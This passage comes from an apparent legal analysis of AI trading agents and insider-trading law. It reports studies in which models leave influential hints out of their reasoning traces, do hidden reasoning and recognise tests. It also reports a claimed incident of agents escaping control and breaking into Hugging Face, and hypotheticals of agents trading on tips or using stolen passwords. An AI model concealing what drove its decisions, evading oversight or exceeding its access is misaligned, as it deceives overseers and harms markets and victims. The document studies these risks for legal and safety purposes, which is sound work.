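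These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its earlier result, probably in part because Young used more explicit hints and a broader test for acknowledgement. Scoring the same 10,276 cases differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A defence lawyer could reasonably ask an expert which of these numbers is the error rate.

The kind of hint matters too. One hint presented the answer as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, which makes it the closest of the six to a stolen earnings report. The models acknowledged it in 79.4% of the cases where it changed their answer, compared with only 35.5% for a reference to their own supposed earlier answer. A model may be more likely to mention information from a suspicious source, but the models still left this hint out about one time in five.

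By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. A bank that stores only its agent's final answers to employees could therefore lose most of the evidence of what influenced the agent.

In trading, the result may also depend on how the information arrives. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as their political views. They put the information in the user's message in some cases and had a software tool return the same text in others. When an answer matched the preference, they checked whether the model had written in its trace that it was tailoring the answer.

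All 15 models recorded this less often when the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails than when they received a summary. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

If the same pattern holds for inside information, a trace is more likely to reveal information that an employee types to the agent than information the agent finds in shared files or the retail owner's inbox. However, a user's politics are very different from news of a merger, so these percentages are not a direct estimate for trades.

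A model may also do some of its reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) and Wang and colleagues (November 2026) both report that newer models are better at this. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested the ability by adding filler text, which gives a model more room to compute but contains no readable reasoning. On one task, the filler raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 51.0% to 61.7%. A short or innocent trace is therefore weak evidence that the model considered nothing else.

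### When the trace mentions a tip that made no difference

A trace can also overstate how much inside information influenced a trade. Suppose the bank's agent has already decided to buy 100,000 shares when the employee's message arrives, and it writes that the merger "strengthens the case" before placing the same order. A prosecutor would quote that line, although the agent would have bought the shares anyway.

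*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) found both kinds of error in GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models decided whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a product and explained each decision in a few sentences. Tafveez then changed one detail at a time in selected cases where the change might matter. Presenting the evidence as a report that the model could look for, instead of as scattered records, reversed 48% to 80% of the decisions, depending on the model. The models mentioned this change in only 20% to 68% of their explanations. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned an increase in the probability of a problem in at least 92% of its explanations, but the increase changed only 30% of its decisions.

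Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured how often each error occurred in eleven frontier models. They gave each model a question with a user's suggested answer and told it to end with a line naming any information it had relied on. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but at most once in four attempts without it. If the model gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, they counted it as making no difference.

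In their final statements, nine of the models credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had influenced them. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 was more discriminating, crediting 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others. A private trace might be more accurate than a final statement. Even so, these figures show that a model that often credits information is not necessarily reliable, since it may also credit information that made no difference.

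### Access logs and reruns

An access log can be better evidence that the tip reached the agent. If the log records that the agent opened the deal file at 10:02 and bought the shares at 10:03, the agent had the file when it placed its order. If the agent opened the file only at 10:04, the file cannot have caused the purchase, although the same news might have reached the agent another way. But a log cannot show that the agent used what it read, and if the agent opens 300 documents before each trade, many of them could have prompted it.

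An investigator can test this more directly by rerunning the agent with the same instructions, prices and documents, sometimes with the tip and sometimes without it, and comparing its orders. Zhou and colleagues recommend such checks in high-stakes settings because a model's own account is too unreliable.

Suppose the agent in the tip case buys the shares in 150 of 200 runs with the tip (75%) and in 20 of 200 runs without it (10%). If the tip never stops the agent from buying when it otherwise would have, then of every 75 purchases made with the tip, 10 would have happened anyway and 65 depended on the tip. The share that depended on the tip is (0.75 − 0.10) / 0.75, or about 87%.

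If the tip sometimes deters the agent, perhaps because the agent recognises inside information and refuses to trade, some of the 10 purchases made without the tip would not have been made with it. Fewer than 10 of the 75 purchases would then have happened without the tip, so the true share is higher. Assuming that the tip never deters the agent therefore favours the bank, and its lawyers would do better to challenge the other assumptions.

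They could start with the number of runs. With 200 in each group, the usual 95% margin of error puts the share between about 80% and 91%. With 20 in each group and the same percentages, the range would be roughly 49% to 97%, too wide to be much use. Repeated runs are necessary because models choose their words partly at random. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that even a year of simulated trading could not distinguish most models if each ran only once.

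The bank could also argue that the investigator had not recreated the conditions on the day of the trade. The developer may have changed or withdrawn the model, or someone may have edited the agent's instructions. Later news is a particular danger, because an agent that can search the live internet during the rerun will find that the merger happened, and a newer model may have learned about it in training. The investigator has to restore the news as it stood at the time of the trade, and should start from the agent's own records up to just before the tip arrived.

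The most important dispute may be over which comparison to use. Deleting the employee's message removes the secret, but it also removes the mention of the company, which may have drawn the agent's attention to the shares. The investigator could instead replace the message with one that names the company and contains only public news. If the agent then bought in 60 of 200 runs, or 30%, the share of purchases that depended on the secret itself would fall from 87% to 60%. In the shared-files case, the investigator would also have to remove every document that revealed the merger, because deleting one of two copies might change nothing.

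An agent might also recognise that it is being tested and behave more cautiously. Gema and colleagues found signs of such recognition in up to 14.1% of one model's traces in one condition, though it was rare in most models.

Even a perfect rerun measures only how often purchases of this kind depended on the tip, which does not prove that this particular purchase did. In a civil case, 87% is well above the more-likely-than-not standard, although a judge might want evidence specific to the actual trade. In a criminal case, a 13% chance that the agent would have bought anyway could easily leave a reasonable doubt.

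Counting purchases can also understate use. As the court recognised in *Adler*, inside information may affect the timing or price of a trade that was already planned. Suppose the agent buys in every run, but on average buys 100,000 shares with the tip and 10,000 without it. The tip accounts for 90,000 of the 100,000 shares, but a count of purchases would show no difference. The investigator should therefore also compare the orders' size, timing and price.

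An agent's profits are a poor substitute for its reasoning trace as evidence that it used information. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, the agents bought the stocks with the best news but earned just as much when the researchers removed the headlines. The news could therefore influence which shares an agent bought without improving its returns.

It is harder to prove that the agent used the tip when it also had another good reason to buy. If a takeover rumour in the newspapers would have been enough to make it buy, removing the tip changes nothing, even if the agent acted on the tip. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats this removal test as only a first attempt at defining a factor's causal responsibility, and also considers how the factor produced the outcome. In its example of a bank's loan formula, someone can follow each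 step and see that an applicant's gender caused a refusal and her credit record did not, but a language model's calculations are much harder to follow.

### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it produces numbers called activations, which influence what it writes next. Researchers can train a probe, a simple program that looks for a pattern in these numbers, such as one that appears when the model treats a statement as true. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed probes to detect strategic deception in 2025. Investigators could use a probe only with a downloadable model or with the developer's help, because they would need access to the model's internals.

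A probe might find signs of the merger news in the model's activations when the agent placed its order. If the agent had just opened the deal file, this would add little to what the access log already shows. It could be more useful if the model had learned the information in training, since no log would show the agent reading it. A deception probe might help show that the agent's report to its manager was dishonest, but that would not prove the agent used the news, since an agent can lie about a trade it would have made anyway.

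To prove use, researchers would have to change the model's activations and see whether the trade order changed. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a small step in this direction. A planted suggestion noticeably shifted two models' answers, although their output seldom mentioned it. The strongest signs of its influence were often at spaces, punctuation and similar marks, which a juror reading the trace would have skipped over. Changing the activations at one such mark shifted the answer.

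Failing to find the tip's influence would not clear the bank either. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) used three methods to test whether a model's later explanation of its decisions depended on a planted statement already known to affect those decisions. None produced evidence of this that survived the study's checks. According to the study, the connection might still exist in a form these methods cannot detect. For now, reruns are easier to explain to a jury than these methods and require less access to the model.

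### What a trace proves under each standard

If only knowing possession is required, as the court suggested in *Teicher*, the trace's faithfulness matters little. A trace that quotes the merger news shows that the agent had the information, even if the news had no effect on the purchase. If the log shows that the agent received the message, a trace that doesn't mention the merger is almost no evidence that the agent lacked the information. The trace would matter more if the log had been lost, as it might be in the retail case. But the government would still have to show that a person or firm knowingly possessed what the agent had read.

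Under the use standard, the trace's value as evidence depends on how often the agent mentions a tip when the purchase depended on it and how often it mentions one when the purchase didn't. An expert could measure both rates in the reruns. Suppose the agent mentions the tip in 80% of the purchases that depended on it and in 10% of those that didn't. A mention is then eight times as likely if the purchase depended on the tip, so finding one in the trace raises the probability that this purchase did from the earlier estimate of 87% to about 98%.

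If the trace doesn't mention the tip, the same rates reduce the probability to about 59%. That helps the bank, but perhaps not enough to win a civil case. For a less faithful model that mentions only 40% of the tips that matter, leaving out the tip would reduce the probability only to about 81%. If the agent credited information as indiscriminately as GPT-5 mini did, at 71% and 65%, a mention of the tip would raise the probability by only about one percentage point.

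These calculations are rough because reruns show only on average which purchases needed the tip. The expert would have to estimate the two rates, perhaps by testing the agent on tips that were clearly decisive or clearly trivial.

If the trace shows that the agent had planned the order before the tip arrived, the investigator could rerun the agent repeatedly from that point without the tip. If it placed the same order at the same time in nearly every run, the government would find it very hard to prove use, whatever the agent wrote about the merger afterwards.

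## When the model's developer could be liable

When a trading agent misuses inside information, the developer's liability depends on whether it committed fraud itself, helped someone else commit fraud, or sold a carelessly made product. The developer did not buy the shares, and it rarely owes a duty to the company whose secret leaked. Investors and regulators still have good reason to look at the developer, because it usually knows more than anyone else about how its model behaves and may have more money than the firm that deployed it.

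### Fraud by the developer itself

To prove that the developer committed the fraud, the SEC would have to show that the developer acted with scienter and deceived someone in connection with a securities trade. In the tip case, any deception lies in the bank's silence towards its client, and the developer made no promise to that client.

Two Supreme Court decisions deal with who commits a fraud when several people contribute to a false statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), investors sued an adviser that had helped write allegedly misleading prospectuses for mutual funds. The Court held that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it, and compared the adviser to a speechwriter. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), an investment banker emailed investors a description of a company's assets that he knew was false. His boss had supplied the description,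 so the banker had not made the statement in the *Janus* sense, but the Court held that sending it with intent to defraud was still a violation.

In *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, Choudhuri argues that AI fits "squarely" within this wider liability for fraudulent schemes because it can spread deceptive information. That is plausible for a system that publishes false news about a company, but an insider trade usually involves no false statement.

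The break-in case is different because an agent that logs in with a stolen password makes a false statement. Under *Janus*, the developer could argue that it is at most like the speechwriter, since it built a system that could write the login but had no control over whether the agent used it. *Lorenzo* would not help the SEC much either, because Lorenzo knew what he was sending.

A developer faces a greater risk of liability when it makes false claims about its product. Suppose it tells customers that its agent never trades on inside information, even though the agent did so in 30 of 200 tests. Customers could sue for misrepresentation. If the developer is a listed company and the claim raised its share price, its shareholders might also have a case under Rule 10b-5, but for ordinary securities fraud rather than insider trading.

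### Helping someone else's fraud

Private investors cannot sue a developer under Rule 10b-5 for aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else break the law. The Supreme Court decided this in *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), reasoning that section 10(b) bans deception but does not mention helping a deceiver. The SEC can bring such cases, a power that Congress confirmed in 1995 and extended in 2010 from knowing to reckless assistance. Prosecutors can also charge aiding and abetting under a general statute that applies to all federal crimes.

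To hold the developer liable for aiding and abetting, the SEC has to prove that another person violated the securities laws and that the developer knowingly or recklessly gave that person substantial assistance. In *SEC v. Apuzzo* (2012), the Second Circuit held that the assistance need not directly cause the fraud, but that the helper must in some sense have wanted the fraud to succeed.

As with the penalties for controlling persons, the requirement that someone else broke the law is hard to meet when an agent chose the trade. If nobody at the bank had scienter, there was no fraud under Rule 10b-5 for the developer to help with. A developer can even benefit from hiding bad test results from a bank. The SEC would need to prove a violation by the bank to hold the developer liable, and the bank's ignorance may mean there was none.

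Criminal liability is narrower still. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, prosecutors must prove that anyone accused of helping with a crime took an active step with the purpose of making it succeed, so knowing that customers might misuse a product is not enough. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, but added that the law is technologically neutral.

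### The programmer who wrote a spoofer's software

The closest precedent concerns Jitesh Thakkar, who ran a small Chicago software company called Edge Financial Technologies. One of his clients was Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London whom US authorities had linked to the 2010 "flash crash", when US share prices briefly collapsed. Like Michael Coscia, Sarao wanted a program to help him with spoofing.

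Sarao needed large orders that other traders could see but would rarely fill. At each price, the exchange filled the earliest orders first, and it sent an order to the back of the queue if the trader increased its size. Edge's "Back-of-Book" function exploited this rule. Whenever a sizeable new order joined the queue behind Sarao's, the program cut his order by one contract, say from 300 to 299. When the next such order arrived, the program restored his to 300, which put it last again. If another trader still filled part of his order, the program cancelled the rest at once.

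The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) quotes the emails in which the two men worked out these details. Edge's consulting agreement noted that Sarao "doesn't want to be hit" on certain orders, meaning he did not want them filled. Prosecutors said Sarao made more than $1 million with the function and that other traders lost more than $10 million. Thakkar received at least $24,200 for the work. He had also served on a committee advising the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, about automated trading.

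Prosecutors charged Thakkar with one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing. Sarao, who had pleaded guilty, testified at the trial in Chicago in 2019. After the government presented its evidence, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy because, as Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) explains, no evidence showed an agreement between the two men. The jury could convict him on the spoofing counts only for aiding and abetting, according to FinanceFeeds' *Jury fails to reach unanimous verdict in spoofing case targeting software developer*.

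Thakkar's lawyer argued that the program had lawful uses and compared him to a phone salesman whose customer uses the phone in a drug deal. Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions* reports that the judge called even the remaining charges a "thin case" and had refused to tell jurors that wilful blindness could substitute for knowledge. The jury split 10–2 in favour of acquittal, and the government dropped the case two weeks after the mistrial.

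The CFTC had sued Thakkar and Edge over the same conduct in January 2018. In the settlement described in *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar* (Rosen, 2020), the agency permanently dropped its claims against Thakkar personally. Edge agreed to give up the $24,200 and pay a $48,400 penalty. It also accepted a two-year ban on programming for traders in CFTC-regulated markets and a permanent ban on selling or keeping Sarao's program.

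The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) found that Edge had known of Sarao's plan and wilfully helped him. In the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020), the agency's enforcement director called this a "case of first impression" that established civil liability for companies that aid such conduct. That overstates its value as a precedent, because Edge neither admitted nor denied the findings and no court had tested them in a contested case.

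### Custom software and general-purpose models

Prosecutors could not convict Thakkar, who had discussed each feature with a spoofer by email, so they would have little chance against a company that sold the same language model to millions of customers. Thakkar knew his client, the market and what the function did to each order, while the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a particular customer trades shares.

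*Artificial Guilt?* draws a similar distinction from two other prosecutions. Employees of the classified advertising site Backpage edited prostitution adverts to disguise them and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's rules. A jury convicted three Backpage executives. FedEx delivered drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated warnings from the authorities, but gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors abandoned the case four days into the trial. Just Security concludes that it matters how detailed the help was, whether the help mainly served criminals, and whether the company shaped its business around them.

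A more recent case shows that an engineer can still be liable for a fraud carried out by others. The CFTC brought an action against Nishad Singh, the former head of engineering at the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for aiding and abetting fraud. Bennett's *CFTC Settlement in Singh Matter Highlights Cooperation Credit* reported the end of that action in April 2026. But Singh was a senior insider at the company that cheated its customers, so he was much closer to the fraud than any outside supplier of a model.

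An AI developer that customises its product can also lose the advantage of knowing little about how its customer trades. If it sends an engineer to a hedge fund for three months to connect the model to the fund's data and tune it for profit, the engineer might learn as much about the fund's methods as Thakkar learned about Sarao's.

### Three kinds of developer

In a civil case under the SEC's recklessness standard, a developer's liability would depend on what it knew, what its tests had shown and whether it could still intervene. These facts differ widely between a company that sells a finished trading agent to funds, one that offers a general model through an online interface, and one that releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download.

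| Developer | Knowledge of the use | What its tests can show | Control after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a trading agent to funds | Knows that the agent trades, and often which data each fund connects | How often this agent trades on simulated tips | Can update the agent, block orders or suspend a fund |
| Offers a general model through an interface | Knows that some customers trade, but seldom which files they connect | How the model behaves in a simulation, without the customer's instructions and data | Can watch for misuse, change the model or close an account |
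| Releases weights | Usually doesn't know who runs the model | The same, until someone retrains the model | None over copies that people have already downloaded |

A company that sells trading agents faces the greatest risk of liability. Suppose one of its engineers, while fixing a fault, sees that a fund manager has told the agent to search a partner firm's confidential deal files and buy shares before the deals are announced. If the company repairs the agent and keeps collecting its fee, the SEC has evidence that it knowingly gave substantial assistance to the manager's violation. Test results showing that the agent might misuse confidential information would be weaker evidence on their own, because they wouldn't show that the company knew of any customer breaking the law.

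This company might also have its own regulatory duties. Husch Blackwell lawyers point out on LexBlog that a system that recommends or makes trades for retail users may legally be giving investment advice. They add that nobody knows whether the adviser would then be the agent's developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool. A developer that counted as an adviser would have a duty under section 204A to prevent the misuse of inside information.

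The developer of a general model can learn more about how customers use it after release, because their messages pass through its servers. It may hold the only readable copy of a reasoning trace in which the agent plans to trade on a tip. Storing that text doesn't amount to knowing its contents if no employee has read it. But if an automated monitor flags the account and an employee confirms that the customer is trading on stolen earnings reports, continuing to serve that customer could be reckless. A developer that monitors its customers closely therefore takes on some legal risk, but it also gains a chance to stop a fraud before becoming an accomplice.

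A developer that releases a model's weights has little liability for what happens afterward. It cannot withdraw the model or see how people use it, and a bank may have removed the model's safeguards through further training. Galeotti's remarks specifically covered people who contribute to open-source projects without intending to assist a crime. A case would have to rest on what the developer knew and did before the release, such as training the model to hide the source of its trades.

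### Negligence, defective products and purely financial loss

A negligence claim does not require scienter. The claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused their loss. Under product liability law, a claimant can often win without proving carelessness if a defect in the product caused the harm. US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, but it does under a new European Union directive.

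The obstacle is the economic loss rule. A person can generally recover financial loss through negligence or product liability only if it follows from an injury to someone or from damage to property other than the product itself. In the Supreme Court's leading case, *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), faulty turbines damaged only themselves, so the companies that had chartered the ships could not recover their repair costs or lost income from the manufacturer in tort. California's highest court applied similar reasoning in 2019 to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak forced thousands of people to leave a Los Angeles neighbourhood.

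Courts justify the rule mainly on the grounds that financial losses can spread without any obvious limit and that businesses that deal with each other can divide the risk by contract. Both reasons apply to trading agents. In the tip case, the bank and the investors who sold too early may lose money, but nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Courts make exceptions, for example where the parties have a special relationship or the defendant gave false information, but an investor who has never dealt with the developer would struggle to use them.

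The hacked company in the break-in case has a better claim if the agent damaged its equipment or, in some courts, its data. It might then recover its legal and investigation costs as well as the cost of repairs.

Some negligence and product liability suits against AI developers concern deaths or injuries, so the economic loss rule does not block them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which Lee and colleagues discuss, a Florida federal court let several claims about a chatbot's design go ahead after the death of a 14-year-old user. In June 2026, the state of Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's risks to public safety. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among the claims. A win for the plaintiffs in either case could help establish that developers owe a duty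 of care, but investors would still have to overcome the economic loss rule.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from claiming in civil cases that the system autonomously caused the harm. The ban comes from AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. Some AI developers had tried this argument, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

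The law expressly preserves other defences and evidence about causation and foreseeability. A California Legislature analysis suggests that this was one purpose of amendments made shortly before the law passed. According to Lee and colleagues, defendants can also argue that someone else shared the fault, and the law creates no strict liability. A developer sued over the shared-files case could therefore argue that it had no reason to expect the bank to leave the deal file unlocked, though not that the agent decided by itself to open it.

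AB 316 also does little against insider trading. It covers civil claims for harm to a plaintiff, so it does not apply to prosecutions, and a state law cannot remove the scienter requirement from a federal securities claim. A developer that denies knowing about a trade is disputing something the SEC has to prove, which is different from blaming the AI. AB 316 also leaves the economic loss rule in place, since that rule concerns the kind of loss and not who or what caused it.

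### How contracts move the loss

A bank trying to recover its losses from the developer usually has a better claim in contract than in negligence, because financial loss is recoverable for breach of contract. The bank would need a promise to rely on, such as a guarantee that the agent ignores files marked confidential.

Business software contracts commonly limit what the supplier has to pay, often to the fees from the previous 12 months. If the bank pays $200,000 a year for the agent and has to pay a $3.6 million penalty, such a cap would leave it to cover at least $3.4 million itself. The contract may also contain an indemnity, in which the customer promises to cover the developer's costs if a third party sues. People who download a model's weights for free normally accept them "as is", with no guarantee.

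A large fund can negotiate for a higher liability cap or access to test results, but a retail investor has to accept the standard terms. Robinhood's terms, for example, made the customer bear the risk of the trades and of "any use of data by third-party AI providers."

These clauses do not affect claims by outsiders such as the SEC or the bank's client. Even between the parties, courts often refuse to enforce an indemnity that would let someone pass on the cost of their own securities fraud, and SEC settlements usually forbid defendants from being reimbursed for their penalties.

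### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The suit tests whether a developer is liable for what its agents do on their own, though it is not a securities case.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the agents' attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards that it builds into its public models, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but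 had publicly disclosed only 27. The state is focusing on foreseeability to prepare for the main defence that AB 316 leaves open.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

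California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Neither requires anything like scienter. The state wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted a violation for every customer who saw a misleading claim about safety.

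A win for California would not show that a developer is liable for a customer's trading agent, because OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the Hugging Face agents. In the tip case, the developer could reply that it sold a model with its safeguards in place and that the bank decided who could send the model messages. The evidence might matter more than the judgment. If an agent built on similar models later broke into a company's server and traded on the company's earnings, the SEC could use OpenAI's record of losing control of its agents to argue that the developer knew of the danger.

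## How European Union and United Kingdom law treat the same trade

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) bans people from using inside information to trade, whether or not they deceived anyone or broke a duty of trust. Insider dealing, the European term for insider trading, is therefore not a kind of fraud under EU law. The United Kingdom kept its own version of MAR after leaving the EU and also has an older criminal offence of insider dealing. If the shares in the tip case traded in Frankfurt or London, a regulator could more easily show that the bank had broken the ban, but punishing the bank or its staff might still require proof of fault.

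### Possession and the presumption of use

Article 8 of MAR, formally *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), applies when a person "possesses inside information and uses that information" to buy or sell. A company counts as a person. The article covers directors, shareholders, people who learn the information through their work and people who have it because they are involved in criminal activities. It also covers anyone else who knows, or ought to know, that they have inside information.

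This avoids several obstacles that a regulator would face under US law. The bank need not owe anyone a duty, and if the employee heard about the merger from a friend, the regulator need not show that the friend gained anything by talking. In the break-in case, it would not matter whether the agent used a stolen password or a software flaw.

The regulator also has less to prove about why the trade took place. The leading case concerned Spector, a listed Belgian company that was buying its own shares for a staff option scheme. *The Use of Inside Information*, a commentary on the case, recounts that a manager, Chris Van Raemdonck, placed two orders for Spector in August 2003. The company bought 19,773 shares at an average of €9.97 and then published good news. By the end of the year the price had reached €12.50. The Belgian regulator fined Spector €80,000 and Van Raemdonck €20,000.

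In *Spector Photo Group NV and Chris Van Raemdonck* (2009), a case referred by a Belgian court, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that trading while possessing inside information creates a presumption of use, which the trader must have a chance to rebut. The regulator doesn't have to prove any mental element (Bloomberg Law, *ECJ Ruling In Spector Photo Group Case Clarifies No Mental Element Required*, 2010). An earlier directive had covered people who exploited information "with full knowledge of the facts", but lawmakers had since dropped that phrase.

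*The Use of Inside Information* objects that if possession and a trade were enough, the word "use" would be unnecessary. It also warns that a country might impose criminal penalties on people whose trades did no harm. MAR has since replaced the directive that the CJEU was interpreting, but MAR's preamble retains the presumption.

### How the ban could apply to a trading agent

Poelzig and Dittrich (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, argue that MAR already covers trades chosen by AI. They reason that an agent can't break Article 8 itself because it is neither a human being nor a company, so the law has to attribute both the trade and the information to somebody else. They think EU law must decide who that is, because MAR is meant to apply in the same way in every member state.

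Poelzig and Dittrich use Article 9(1) to determine whose trade it is. The article gives companies a defence when employees trade on their behalf, which companies would not need unless their employees' trades counted as their own. Poelzig and Dittrich apply the same principle to software that does an employee's job, so they attribute the trade to the firm or individual running the agent.

They point out that the main ban in Article 8 refers to someone who "possesses" inside information, while another paragraph uses the words "knows or ought to know". They conclude that a firm can possess information that none of its staff has read. But the agent must have taken the information in, not just been able to find it. In *Spector*, the CJEU presumed use because inside information normally becomes part of a trader's decision, and it can become part of an agent's decision only if the agent takes it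 in. In the shared-files case, the firm would therefore possess the merger news once the agent read the deal file, not when the file was left unlocked.

The firm would then have to rebut the presumption that it used the inside information. Poelzig and Dittrich think this would be almost impossible, because the firm usually can't reconstruct how a complex model reached its decision. Firms might have to stop using their most capable agents on large collections of data, even though those agents can make markets more efficient.

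Poelzig and Dittrich propose extending the Article 9(1) defence. It currently protects a firm that possesses inside information but has effective barriers between that information and the people who make its trading decisions. They would also protect a firm that keeps inside information away from its AI agent, for example by restricting the agent's access to sensitive files, adopting rules for its use and training staff. In a shorter summary of their argument, they add continuous monitoring.

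They call this defence "compliance by design" and would apply it to individuals by analogy, because otherwise an employee who operated the agent could be liable while the employer was not. The precautions would have to be reasonable given the available technology, the risk and the cost. A case would then depend mainly on the quality of the barriers, which a regulator can inspect, rather than on how the model reached its decision.

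### Objections to this approach

Poelzig and Dittrich acknowledge that lawyers usually equate possessing information with knowing it. *Spector* gives this view some support, because the CJEU assumed that an insider in Van Raemdonck's position would be aware of what he was doing. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the court in the case, would have required that the trader knew, or ought to have known, that the information was inside information. A retail investor whose agent read an email the investor had not opened may not meet that test.

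In the tip and shared-files cases, the regulator may not need this disputed step. Article 9(1) implies that a firm can be "in possession of inside information" even if the person trading for it is not. The bank could therefore possess the merger news through its deal team, whatever the agent had read. Possession through software matters more in the retail and break-in cases, where perhaps no person knew the information.

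Rebutting the presumption may also be easier than Poelzig and Dittrich suggest. A firm could rerun the agent without the inside information to show that it would have placed the same order, even if nobody could explain the model's internal calculations. This would not help a firm whose agent had relied on the information.

The wording of Article 9(1) causes the same difficulty as the US defence for firms. A firm's arrangements must "effectively ensure" that the natural person who made the decision did not possess the information, but when an AI agent trades, there may be no such person. If the agent has read the deal file, the firm's information barrier has also failed. Poelzig and Dittrich argue that the article protects firms that took proper precautions against employee misconduct, and that the same reasoning applies to software. EU courts often interpret legislation by its purpose, so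 they might accept this argument for firms.

The analogy is weaker for individuals. The first paragraph of Article 9 protects a "legal person", while the next two protect any "person", which suggests that the drafters chose the narrower term deliberately. Poelzig and Dittrich argue that lawmakers in 2014 were thinking of fixed algorithms and left a gap by accident. They add that the rule against stretching criminal law does not prevent an analogy that helps the defendant. Even if a court agreed, an investor who gave an agent access to every work email would struggle to show that they had taken reasonable precautions.

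The most serious limit, which Poelzig and Dittrich accept, is that fines and criminal penalties require proof of fault even if a firm has broken the ban. In Germany, insider dealing is a crime if it is intentional and can lead to a fine if it is grossly careless. The European Court of Human Rights has treated heavy administrative fines for market abuse as criminal penalties, so the presumption of innocence applies to those too. Poelzig and Dittrich argue that if people could not predict the agent's decisions, a regulator could not prove that those people acted intentionally, recklessly or negligently.

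That seems too generous to deployers. An engineer may be unable to predict which shares an agent will buy but still be grossly careless in giving it access to every deal file. The argument is more convincing for the bank whose agent learned of a merger from a meeting title in the scheduling software. Even then, a regulator might be able to make the bank give up its profit, if the court regarded this as a remedy and not a punishment.

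### Secret inputs and conclusions from public data

An agent can also produce price-sensitive information itself. Poelzig and Dittrich give the example of an AI that estimates a supermarket's sales from satellite images of its car parks. The estimate may be precise, valuable and unknown to anyone else, but under MAR's preamble, research based on publicly available data should not in itself count as inside information. Data can be publicly available even if it is expensive to obtain or analyse, provided other investors could lawfully get it too.

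The agent may therefore trade on its own estimate of a supermarket's sales, but not on the unpublished sales figures in a confidential memo. The same principle protects some less useful research, such as studying trading patterns to predict a large investor's next order. An AI that does this can buy first, which makes the investor's purchase more expensive. Poelzig and Dittrich would remove this protection because such trading discourages investors from doing their own research.

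The CJEU's April 2026 decision in *Brännelius* made it less clear which data are public. *When Is Information Public Under the European Market Abuse Regulation?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) sets out the facts. At 2:34 p.m. on 14 May 2018, a Swedish municipal company emailed five interested companies and 22 other people that Hybricon, a listed bus maker, had lost a contract. A Hybricon manager tipped off a shareholder, who passed the advice to another shareholder. By 2:40 p.m., one had sold 31,000 shares and the other had placed an order to sell 73,000. Hybricon announced the news at 3:22 p.m., and its share price fell sharply.

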